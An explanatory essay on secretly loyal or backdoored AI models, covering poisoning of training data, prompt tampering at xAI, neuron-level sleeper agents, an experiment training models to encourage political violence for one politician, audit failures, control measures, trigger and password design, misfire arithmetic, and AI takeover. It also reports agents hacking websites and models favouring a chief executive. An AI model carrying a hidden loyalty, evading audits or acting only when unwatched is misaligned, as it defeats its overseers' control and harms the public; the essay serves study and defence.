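In 2025 one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek included it in the training data for its prominent R1 model. Users who knew about the text could then get around the model's safeguards. The method worked for whoever used it, so it did not make R1 loyal to anyone.

Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs to be inside the company or to have broken in. Such an attacker has much more control, because they can study the company's filters and prepare examples that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check this data less carefully, since they expect poisoned data to come from the internet and not from their own staff. However, some of the data comes from users' ratings of answers, which a group of outsiders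 could try to skew.

### Changes to a finished model

An insider can also change a deployed model's instructions without altering its training. This happened twice at xAI in 2025. In February, a change to the instructions affected what Grok could say about Musk and Donald Trump, and the company's chief engineer blamed a single employee. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation, in breach of its policies, but did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

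In both cases, one person could apparently change a product with millions of users without a colleague's approval. But users noticed almost at once, because the changes affected ordinary conversations, and in February they could get Grok to repeat its instructions. Nobody can read a loyalty out of a model's weights that easily. An insider who wanted to stay hidden would also have avoided a change that everyone could see.

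An attacker doesn't need access to any company to tamper with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. People download these models, fine-tune them and share the results, so a user may get a copy that several strangers have altered. In November 2026 Microsoft described two ways of exploiting this. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can make coding agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine. Other Microsoft researchers changed the weights directly. According to *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network, could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI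 agents* that the technique is called Lazarus and needs no retraining.

These attacks make an agent carry out a command when a trigger appears. That is a backdoor, which is very different from a model that pursues somebody's interests. But the attacks cast some doubt on an earlier judgement by Banerjee and Aarne, who gave direct editing of the weights a low priority because it leaves clear traces. Their examples were deleting weights and adding random noise, either of which makes a model noticeably worse. Editing a handful of neurons is a far smaller change. Still, Microsoft found that frontier agents could identify the altered weights.

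A downstream attacker who alters a copy of a model reaches only the people who use that copy, so this route is unlikely to put a secretly loyal model in every ministry at once. The danger is greater if an army builds its systems on a free model from an uncertain source.

### An AI system as the attacker

A misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, could try to give its own aims to the next model, with no human principal. Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI agent working inside a frontier company is in the position of an insider, since it can have permissions like an employee's and may help produce training data and run tests for its successor. They add that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

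An AI attacker has much less to lose than a person. The threat of prison is what mainly deters a human employee, but an AI cannot go to prison, and its developer may have planned to replace it anyway. A company would therefore have to rely on preventing or detecting the attack.

### Whether colleagues would notice

The most natural objection to an executive plot is that too many people would see it. Engineers collect the data, review each other's code, run the tests and look into odd results. An executive who wanted to implant a loyalty in the model would have to ask some of them for help, and any of them might refuse, resign or go to a journalist.

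The Forethought report accepts this for 2025 but argues that automated researchers could later replace these witnesses. Pistillo and colleagues have collected figures that give this some support. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read about 50 of them. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that humans see at most about one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, monitors referred between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions for review. Both companies still have human staff, but most of what the agents do is seen only by other AI systems.

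The AI systems doing the research would also have to agree. Forethought recommends training them to refuse any request to insert a secret loyalty, but admits that this is hard to do without also blocking legitimate research. Some evidence suggests that current models favour their boss. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories as subordinates to a chief executive. The models took actions that served the chief executive's personal incentives, and control tests suggested that the company's own interests, such as an approaching earnings target, did not explain this. Favouring the boss in a decision is less serious than sabotaging the next model, so the result does not settle how a model would respond to an explicit order to do that.

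Banerjee responds to the argument from automation by arguing that ordering AI researchers to implant a loyalty creates a record. Human conspirators can talk in person without leaving one, but an attacker who relies on automated researchers has to type an instruction, in something close to ordinary language, that is specific enough to produce the intended loyalty. A company might be unable to follow everything its AI researchers do, but it can keep the messages people send them and search those for anything suspicious. Banerjee considers this much more manageable than monitoring the AI systems themselves, which may become far more capable than the people checking them.

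The proposal has some gaps. A misaligned AI needs no instruction from a human, and a human's instruction may look like normal work, because researchers who study secret loyalties have to build models that have them. The Forethought report suggests that reviewers compare such requests with the person's official duties, or that several people approve them beforehand. Attackers could also target the monitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al.) mentions an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens conversations for harmful content.

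The largest gap is that the chief executive may be able to switch off the logging or decide who reads the logs. Monitoring of orders should therefore work well against a lone researcher but rather badly against the chief executive, unless someone outside the executive's control keeps a copy of the logs. A Forethought paper recommends that companies share information with trusted outsiders about who uses their AI and for what.

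### Davidson's three levels of security

In the January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson sorts the possible defences into three levels, Plan C, Plan B and Plan A, by how well a company secures its models and data.

Under Plan C, the company audits the trained model for hidden aims and does nothing else reliably. An attacker can get around the audit by replacing the model after the auditors have finished, which Davidson thinks would probably be the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI. The replacement could be a version trained to be loyal, or the same model with different instructions. Better auditing would not help, since the auditors never see the model that the public uses.

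Plan B adds a guarantee that the deployed model is the one the auditors examined. A company can check this with a hash, a short string computed from all the model's weights that changes if even one weight changes. The Forethought report recommends computing the hash immediately after training, storing it in several safe places and regularly checking the models in use against it. Banerjee and Aarne would also require more than one person to approve each release. A hash of the weights would not have detected the prompt changes at xAI, so Davidson's guarantee covers the prompt as well. Hashing does not work during training because the weights change constantly.

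With this guarantee in place, an attacker has to get the loyalty into the model before the audit, and the model has to pass. Davidson doubts that audits would be enough even then. If the loyalty depends on a password, the auditors would have to find the loyalty without knowing the password.

Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the data that went into the model. The company can filter the data before training, and auditors can examine it later if the model behaves strangely. An attacker can no longer slip in unlogged examples. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that prevents changes to data once it is written, and a record of which model wrote each piece of AI-generated text. They also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples to check that nobody has disabled the filters.

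A complete record of the training data is only useful if someone can recognise the poisoned examples in it. Banerjee and Aarne describe *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov and colleagues, in which the poisoned examples looked harmless. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced still failed to filter them out. Davidson accepts that Plan A might fail against attacks like this. Further precautions could include hiding the details of the filters from most staff and taking extra care with data generated partway through training. The Forethought report also proposes giving auditors the training code and its history, which a record of the data would not include.

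Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because very capable AI would speed up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, Plan B is the most likely. Davidson would therefore put about 55 percent of new research effort into Plan B, 40 percent into Plan A and 5 percent into Plan C, where the problem is ordinary security, which better machine learning cannot solve.

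### What developers do now

In January 2026 Davidson suspected that frontier companies were still at Plan C, with audits but no reliable way to prevent a swap. The companies have published too little for outsiders to check this. According to Pistillo and colleagues, disclosures of how much research the companies have handed to AI are voluntary and sporadic, and each company uses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to write a common reporting standard, starting with how much reviewing and decision-making the companies have handed to AI.

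Anthropic and OpenAI run AI monitors over their internal agents. The public does not know whether the same monitoring applies to the chief executive, or who could turn it off. Kwon and colleagues advise developers not to trust anyone with access to training by default, including executives. Banerjee is not confident that the companies have the monitoring, logging and security that the defence requires. Companies may lack them because, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, many of these measures slow research down, which keeps companies from adopting them.

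## Experiments in training a loyalty to a named person

An attacker with access to a model's training still has to produce the loyalty they want. Lamerton and Roger's paper, released in May 2026 and revised in June, shows some of what this requires.

The researchers used Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in versions with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained each one to favour a real politician, whom the paper calls A, in one kind of conversation. When a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model was to encourage the user, even towards sabotage, terrorism or political violence. With anyone else it was to act as an ordinary assistant, for example by suggesting advocacy groups to a frustrated but peaceful supporter of A, or by refusing to help an extremist who supported another politician.

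This loyalty activates without a password when the model recognises a type of person with a type of plan, so its trigger is more flexible than that of a simple backdoor. The range of actions is still narrow, because the model only encourages the user and never looks for other ways to help A.

### How reliably the loyalty appeared

Lamerton and Roger wanted test conversations that differed from the training data, since otherwise they might have measured only whether the models recognised familiar wording. Models from DeepSeek and Meta had written the training conversations, so the researchers had Grok 4 write the test ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then judged whether the trained model had encouraged extreme action at any point.

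The activation rate is the share of conversations with A's extremist supporters in which the model encouraged the supporter. Situation selectivity is the share of conversations about A with users who are not extremist supporters in which the loyalty did not activate. Person selectivity is the share of conversations with other politicians' extremist supporters in which it did not activate.

| Model | Activation rate | Situation selectivity | Person selectivity |
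|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no counter-examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poisoned data | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poisoned data | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% poisoned data | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

At all three sizes, the main models encouraged the extremist about 70 percent of the time and rarely activated when they should not have. Each activation rate comes from 200 conversations, so the true figure could be six or seven percentage points higher or lower. The researchers read 50 of the judged conversations and agreed with the judge on 45. In the other five, the judge had wrongly detected a loyalty, so the rates are probably slightly too high.

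The training hardly changed the models' behaviour in ordinary conversations, so someone using one for everyday work would have had no reason to suspect a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities P that the original model gave to each possible next word fragment with the probabilities Q that the trained model gave. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all the fragments, and is zero when the two models agree exactly. For the main models it was less than 0.006.

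The counter-examples, in which the model refuses the wrong user or the wrong cause, mattered. Lamerton and Roger trained another model of 7 billion weights without them. It encouraged A's extremist supporters a little more often, but the judge also detected the behaviour with 39 of 100 extremists who opposed A. It appeared with 19 of 100 extremists who supported someone else, though the researchers' check on the judge suggests the true figure is nearer 13. These mistakes clustered on politicians who resembled A, so the model seems to have learned loyalty to a category of politician. It made this mistake in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and in none of 11 for another.

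If an attacker poisoned a real company's data, the poisoned examples would be mixed with the developer's ordinary material. Lamerton and Roger imitated this by adding different amounts of ordinary conversation to a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, so that the poisoned share was 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent. Activation rates were somewhat lower than for the main models but did not fall steadily with dilution, and the differences between the three mixtures are small enough to be chance. The result suggests that the proportion of poisoned data matters little, as Souly and colleagues found for simpler backdoors. Because the number of poisoned examples stayed roughly constant, it does not show how few would be enough.

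### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only inputs and outputs, as an outsider would. They gave the auditor five increasing levels of information and tried two approaches at each level.

One approach used fixed sets of questions. The auditor could ask the model outright whom it served, or write the first words of the model's answer, or of its private notes, and let it continue. The auditor could also drop the chat format so that the model simply continued a text, or have the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. For each of these five techniques, the researchers collected 30 answers per model at each level. The other approach was Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a role in a longer conversation and scores what the model does. The results for the three main models were:

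| What the auditor knew | Fixed questions that revealed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyalty never activated |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyalty never activated |
| Also the kind of user who activates this one | 0% | Loyalty never activated |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0–17% | Scores close to those of unmodified models |
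| Both | 0–33% | Loyalty activated in 40–50% of conversations |

The zeros come from small samples. Zero revelations in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, and zero in 150 answers, the total for one model at one level of auditor knowledge, is compatible with up to about 2 percent. The 17 percent was the best result for an auditor who knew only the politician, and came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. The average over all five techniques at that level was between 3 and 6 percent. No technique did better than about 3 percent on the models trained on diluted data.

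This kind of questioning also produces confessions to loyalties the models do not have. The judge flagged 106 answers across all the models as revelations, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them. An auditor who did not already know the right answer could not have reliably told the true confessions from the false ones.

Petri's results were confusing even when the auditor knew both the politician and the kind of user. Lamerton and Roger read these conversations and saw the loyalty in 40 percent of them for the smallest and largest models and in 50 percent for the middle one. But the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the same kind of encouragement in 70 percent of its conversations, more often than the version trained to be loyal. In a forum post, Lamerton and Roger explain that the behaviour consists of helping a user with a request, and weak models often help when they should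 refuse. They suggest that the counter-examples made the trained models more benign overall. An auditor who only counted harmful answers could therefore have mistaken the unmodified model for the loyal one.

Comparing several politicians gives a clearer result. When the researchers put other names into the fixed questions, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyal behaviour in 18 percent of answers for A and in 4 to 8 percent for four alternatives. An auditor could in principle run such comparisons for every plausible principal in every plausible situation, but Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive. With 50 candidates, 40 situations and 20 Petri conversations for each pair, it would take 40,000 conversations, which a large developer could probably afford. It would be harder to make sure that the 40 situations include one that triggers the loyalty.

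### Inspecting the training data

The researchers had more success searching the training data for poisoned examples. They drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. At 12.5 percent poisoned data, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of five were, and at 3.125 percent, one of three.

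The share of flagged conversations that were poisoned fell from 71 to 33 percent because the samples contained fewer poisoned conversations, while the monitor raised two false alarms in every mixture. Two false alarms in 100 conversations are easy to check by hand, but if only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, the same rate would produce about 200 false alarms for each poisoned conversation. The monitor also missed some poisoned conversations. A sample of 100 from the 12.5 percent mixture should contain about a dozen, but only five got the top rating.

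Lamerton and Roger argue that one such find would be enough to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason for a company's data to show an assistant giving guidance on political violence. They also think better instructions to the monitor would reduce the false alarms. Both points depend on the poisoned examples being blatant. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead use innocuous-looking data, as in *Phantom Transfer*, and that this might defeat the monitor entirely.

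### What the experiment leaves open

The largest model in the study had 32 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model. The models gave encouragement in a conversation and could do nothing else. None made a plan, waited for a better moment, tried to gain influence or arranged to pass its loyalty on. Forethought's January 2026 note describes a much more ambitious loyalty, which a model pursues at all times.

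The loyalty was also less robust than one would expect from the 70 percent figure, appearing less often when Petri held a free conversation than in the prepared tests. The models trained on diluted data showed it in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations, even when Petri knew both the politician and the kind of user. These models may therefore have passed audits partly because there was little loyalty to detect. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker with better data could close this gap, which would make the danger greater than their results indicate. But they also suggest that a loyalty that generalises better might be easier to detect.

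The current dispute is over whether similar methods could produce a much broader loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats this as an open question. So does *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and includes the question of how broad a test model's activation and action can be.

### The dispute over broad loyalties

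Joe Kwon, lead author of the general definition of secret loyalty, expects a broad loyalty to need far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. A loyal model has to learn what its principal wants and apply this to situations that never came up in training, while a backdoor only has to link a cue to a response. If Kwon is right, this helps defenders, because an attacker would have to get much more suspicious material past the filters.

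A commenter on Kwon's argument strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how one of its secret supporters would behave. Without further training, one could describe such a role in the model's instructions, add a code word, and expect the model to play the part. The commenter thinks training would only have to connect a cue with a pattern the model has already learned, since pretraining text is full of advertisers, propagandists and employees with hidden agendas. This would work less well for an obscure or invented organisation, whose wishes the model could not have learned.

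Kwon accepted that the model does not need to learn these facts, but argued that it does need a lasting disposition to act on them. If an attacker trained a model on examples of unusually frank advice to users who want to help the Party, it might learn to give such advice and still write honest code for an American military drone programme. Kwon also doubted that playing a well-known character is the same as reasoning strategically on behalf of a principal. The commenter replied that the two sound about equally complex, and suspected that neither needs much fine-tuning. Both Kwon and the commenter said that experiments would be needed to settle the matter.

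Lamerton and Roger provide the best direct comparison. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed sentence triggered a fixed declaration of love for A. This backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach its rate of around 70 percent. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which supports Kwon.

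The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The backdoor worked early, but it misfired in up to 21 percent of conversations without the cue, and the misfires did not fall to 1 percent until about 16,000 examples. To work reliably with few misfires, the backdoor needed about a quarter as much data as the loyalty. A broad loyalty may also need little data, since the model trained without counter-examples became loyal to similar politicians too, which was not intended. Much of the data may be needed to keep a loyalty within its limits. That would partly reconcile the two positions, since an attacker might need few examples to give a model a general leaning and many more to keep it hidden.

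### Narrow training that spreads

Other experiments have found that a little training on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior well beyond that subject. Betley, Cocola and colleagues call this weird generalization in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless-looking details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model took on Hitler's persona and became generally hostile, although the training data never named him. It could also learn to take on the persona only when a cue was present.

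These results support the commenter on one point, since the model supplied the character from its own knowledge and needed very few examples. They are less encouraging for an attacker who needs a precise result. The bird-naming model began to answer as if it were in a different century, which its training examples had not asked for. The same paper describes a model trained on the aims of the benevolent robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the aims of that film's murderous robot, which were the opposite of those it was trained on.

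In emergent misalignment, a model trained in one kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, after models they fine-tuned on insecure code became hostile to people. The hostility did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the models had learned something about what sort of assistant writes insecure code for people who have not asked for it.

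Training data other than code can have the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations had this effect on models from three developers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning on risky financial data, but about 41 percent of its answers were misaligned afterwards. Someone who tried to make a model loyal by training it on many examples of deception might get a deceptive model with no particular loyalty.

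It is unclear how often this would happen. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models. The effect was stronger in larger models, which an ambitious attacker would be using. But the models mastered their narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training earlier avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90 percent of task performance. A patient attacker could presumably also stop training early.

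The spread also seems to follow patterns. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found it broad but uneven, and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the strength of a trained persona in its original subject often predicts its strength in others. Such predictions would help an attacker avoid side effects and help an auditor know where to look for them.

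*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet agree on why the effects of narrow training spread so far. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare. Banerjee doubts that unwanted spread will stop attackers. That doubt is fair for narrow loyalties, since Lamerton and Roger's counter-examples kept the behaviour almost entirely within its limits. A broad loyalty is harder to confine this way, because the attacker cannot write a counter-example for every situation the model might meet.

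### The attacker's own alignment problem

Implanting a loyalty is a version of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a forum essay comparing planted loyalties with hidden goals that arise by accident, an attacker wins only if the model has the specific goal they chose, and they must also be confident that it does. If alignment turns out to be very hard, accidental misalignment becomes more likely and successful loyalties less likely. Some of the concern about secret loyalties assumes that alignment will not be that hard. In the discussion under *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a reply describes the scenario as one in which developers are fairly good at giving models goals and emergent misalignment is not a great worry.

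An attacker would find it hard to be confident that a model's secret loyalty would hold when needed. Lamerton and Roger's models failed to show their loyalty in about three of every ten prepared tests. That failure rate is tolerable for an attacker who wants to influence many conversations, but it might not be for a single seizure of power, particularly as copies with the same weights may fail in the same way at the same moment. An attacker can rehearse parts of the plot in simulations, but a capable model might recognise a simulation and behave differently when the power is real.

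The system might then keep the power it had seized. The essay points out that the attacker and the defenders can both lose, for instance if the attacker hands power to apparently loyal AI systems that turn out to have another hidden goal. A reader commenting on the forum copy of Forethought's report on coups argues that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take over, because the plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to keep it in check.

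The essay cites Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the report and infers from this that defences against secret loyalties might also reduce the chance of an AI takeover. His reasoning is that a plotter who cannot build a loyal system is less likely to hand power to a treacherous one. But according to the essay, the risk of betrayal probably would not deter many people. It gives the example of an attacker who would accept a 90 percent chance of AI takeover in return for a 10 percent chance of a loyal superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

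An attacker who relies on such a system is gambling that it is really loyal. Let p be the chance that it is, W what the attacker would gain from success, and L what they would lose if the system kept power for itself, both compared with their present prospects. Leaving aside the chance of getting caught, the gamble is worthwhile when p × W is greater than (1 − p) × L. At p = 0.1, W has to be more than nine times L. An executive with a comfortable life and a family might not value success that highly. One who was convinced that a rival was about to seize power, or that a misaligned AI would soon take over anyway, would have much less to lose and might go ahead at far worse odds.

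## Dormancy, triggers and orders

An attacker who accepts those odds must also decide what will activate the loyalty. The choice affects how many copies of the model respond to the trigger and how likely someone is to discover the loyalty by accident beforehand.

### Two policies in one model

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a formula for dormancy. The paper is about AI agents that carry a hidden destructive rule, such as one to delete an organisation's data, but the formula fits a loyalty equally well:

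p(a | s) = p_mal(a | s) when T(s) = 1

p(a | s) = p_benign(a | s) when T(s) = 0

Here a is the system's next action, such as writing a sentence or running a command, and p(a | s) is the probability of that action in situation s. Matsuoka splits s into four parts: the user's input, the surrounding documents and tools, the system's stored memory, and the software that connects the model to everything else. The trigger condition T equals 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The system follows a malicious policy when T is 1 and an ordinary one otherwise. A misfire occurs when the malicious policy takes over although the attacker wanted T to be 0.

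Real models don't follow the formula exactly, because the same weights produce both policies and a cue only makes the hidden behaviour more likely. Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, often failed to show their loyalty when the cue was present and occasionally showed it when the cue was absent. The formula also doesn't specify how broad the malicious policy is.

### What can switch a loyalty on

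The simplest trigger is a password, a string or phrase that is very unlikely to appear by chance. The loyalty has no effect until the model reads the password, and can stay dormant forever if nobody sends it. A model that handles email or browses the web could come across the password in a message or on a page, so the principal doesn't have to type it in person.

A secret loyalty that activates on a set date does not require the attacker to send a signal. Researchers have built test models that respond to the year in their instructions. But a model has no clock and learns the date from its instructions or from documents, so an auditor can tell it that the year is 2031 and observe how it behaves. The attacker also has to choose the date before release and cannot postpone it if the plot is not ready. An event trigger, such as a declaration of martial law, would be more flexible, but a false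 news report could activate the loyalty early.

The trigger can also be a topic or a setting. *Secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a model that detects it is working in a US government environment and begins to introduce subtle bugs. The 2025 report from Forethought described military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the armed forces deploy them. Matsuoka adds that an agent could respond to a language, a country, a particular tool or a set of permissions. A model can use its setting to distinguish real use from tests without any signal from the attacker, because a laboratory lacks many things that a ministry's network contains. This fails if testers build a convincing imitation of the ministry.

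An authenticated order is a message that the model accepts as coming from its principal. It can contain new instructions, so the principal can decide at the last moment what the copies of the model should do, whereas a password can only start what the attacker prepared in advance. The main example in Matsuoka's paper is Order 66 from the *Star Wars* films, which turns an army of cloned soldiers against its commanders. The order is sent openly, and only the implants that make the soldiers obey it are secret.

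Finally, the model may decide for itself when to act, without a signal from anyone. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, the best strategy for such a model is probably to behave well for a long time and act only when it has enough leverage to seize power for the principal or make the principal's position secure.

This last kind of loyalty is not strictly dormant, even if the model's behaviour looks the same from outside. As Joe Kwon explains in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, the model has to weigh its opportunities and risks, potentially with every input. Even when it decides not to act, this reasoning may leave traces in its internal activity. Kwon admits that methods for finding such traces are still somewhat aspirational.

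A loyalty triggered by a password, date, setting or order can stay idle until that cue appears. The model still has to process every input to recognise the cue, but it can check for a string without reasoning about a principal or a plan, so there is less for an auditor to find. Loyalties triggered by a setting are less clearly idle, since a model that has to work out whether it is really inside a ministry is already doing part of the reasoning that Kwon describes.

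### Narrow and broad triggers

A narrow trigger is hard to find by trial and error. If only one password activates a loyalty, an auditor could hold a million conversations with the model and never see it. Triggers that depend on web pages, tools or earlier turns of a conversation are also hard to find, because there are so many possible combinations. Matsuoka points out that tests in a chat window cannot certify how a model will behave when it runs inside other software.

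This protection also makes the loyalty harder to activate, because the password has to reach the right copies. If an army runs the model on a closed network, the principal would need an accomplice inside, or a document that passes the network's checks, to deliver it. Copies that never read the password would go on serving the government, so if only half of the army's systems were activated, the government could use the rest against the principal.

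A password can also leak. It works on every copy of the model, so Matsuoka compares it to a security flaw in widely used software, which an insider could reveal or another attacker could discover. The person who activates a model may therefore not be the one who implanted the hidden behaviour. If the model obeys whoever holds the password, a thief can take it over. If the password only activates a loyalty to one politician, the thief cannot redirect the model but can publicly show that the loyalty exists.

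It may be possible to recover a trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them the behaviour. The Microsoft researchers used this to build a scanner that has the model produce text, looks for leaked training examples, and reconstructs the trigger from them.

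Vaguer triggers seem to leak less readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same approach on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to Harry Potter. It lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. A larger sample would probably have contained more such texts, but an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to pick them out. Narrower triggers may therefore not always be safer for the attacker. An exact phrase is almost impossible to guess, but the model may have memorised it, whereas a theme combined with a tone leaves no single string to recover.

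With a broad trigger, the principal doesn't have to deliver a signal. Every copy can act when its own situation calls for it, including copies that the principal has lost contact with. But in any conversation, the model could then reveal its loyalty at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. A model with good judgement could reduce this risk by acting rarely, if it can tell when someone is watching.

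### How often a loyalty would misfire

The number of misfires depends on how many near misses occur, meaning conversations that resemble the ones that should activate the model. Lamerton and Roger's model with 7 billion weights revealed its loyalty in 1.5 percent of 200 such conversations. The illustrative calculation below assumes that this misfire rate would hold in real use and that each near miss carries the same independent chance of a misfire.

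If the misfire rate is q, n near misses produce n × q misfires on average, and the chance of no misfire is (1 − q)ⁿ. The researchers' sample was small, so the table also gives results for both ends of their 95 percent confidence interval.

| Misfire rate | Average misfires in 10,000 near misses | Chance of none in 300 near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (upper end) | 430 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1.5% (measured) | 150 | about 1% |
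| 0.5% (lower end) | 50 | about 22% |

Near misses would accumulate quickly in a popular product. If one conversation in 100,000 were a near miss, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 near misses and about 15 misfires daily.

Suppose the attacker expects a million near misses before the plot is ready and wants an even chance that none of them causes a misfire. The misfire rate would then have to be below about 7 in 10 million, more than 20,000 times lower than the measured rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, the attacker would have to run about 4.3 million near-miss conversations without a misfire. Another AI system could write these conversations, but a test on that scale would be hard to hide inside a company.

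Better training would lower the rate of false activations, which the counter-examples in the same experiment had already cut about fifteenfold. A different trigger can also help. In the Back-Reveal experiment that Matsuoka describes, agents sent out stored information when two or three specific words from a subject area appeared together. The hidden behaviour activated more than 96 percent of the time on average, and the rate of false activations was below 0.3 percent. Even at that rate, 10,000 near misses could produce up to 30 false activations.

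A misfire harms the plot only if somebody notices it and recognises it as a sign of something worse. If people noticed and reported one misfire in 100, the chance of at least one report from the 150 misfires in the table would be about 78 percent. If they reported one in 1,000, it would be about 14 percent. How often people notice depends on what the loyalty does. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged political violence, which a shocked user might well make public. A slightly biased summary of a policy paper would probably attract no attention. Even a shocking answer could pass for an ordinary failure of safety training, because models with no secret loyalty sometimes give such answers.

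A random 12-letter password should misfire far less often. There are about 95 quadrillion possible 12-letter strings. If users typed a trillion of these at random, the chance that any matched the password would be about 1 in 95,000.

This assumes that the model responds only to the whole password, but backdoors are often less exact. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor at high rates. If the first six letters of the imaginary password were enough, there would be only about 309 million possibilities, and a trillion random strings would contain the right one more than 3,000 times. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

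Other evidence points to a narrower response. The model in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) had learned to give the verdict "benign" when its input cited one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected it to react to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests of 42 variations showed that it had learned something more specific. How exact a trigger is therefore seems to depend on how the attacker trains it. Even after long training, Lamerton and Roger's fixed-sentence backdoor misfired much more often than one would calculate for a random password.

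### Recognising the principal

A human agent can recognise a superior's face or voice, but a model often receives only text, and anybody can type that they are the defence minister. If the model relies on a password or a private fact, someone could steal either. The attacker could instead train it to recognise the principal's writing style, but an imitator could copy that, especially if the principal is a public figure whose speeches are easy to find.

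A digital signature would be much harder to forge. The principal would sign each order with a secret key, and the model would check the signature against a matching public key. The model would probably have to run a program to do this, which would leave an unexplained signature check in the records of its actions. A valid signature would also prove only that the order was signed with the principal's key. Someone might have stolen the key or forced the principal to sign.

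The model also has to keep up with what the principal wants. An obedient model learns of any change from the next order, if the order gets through. A model that serves the principal's interests without orders has to find out by contacting the principal or following the news. Investigators can intercept messages to the principal, and the news can be false.

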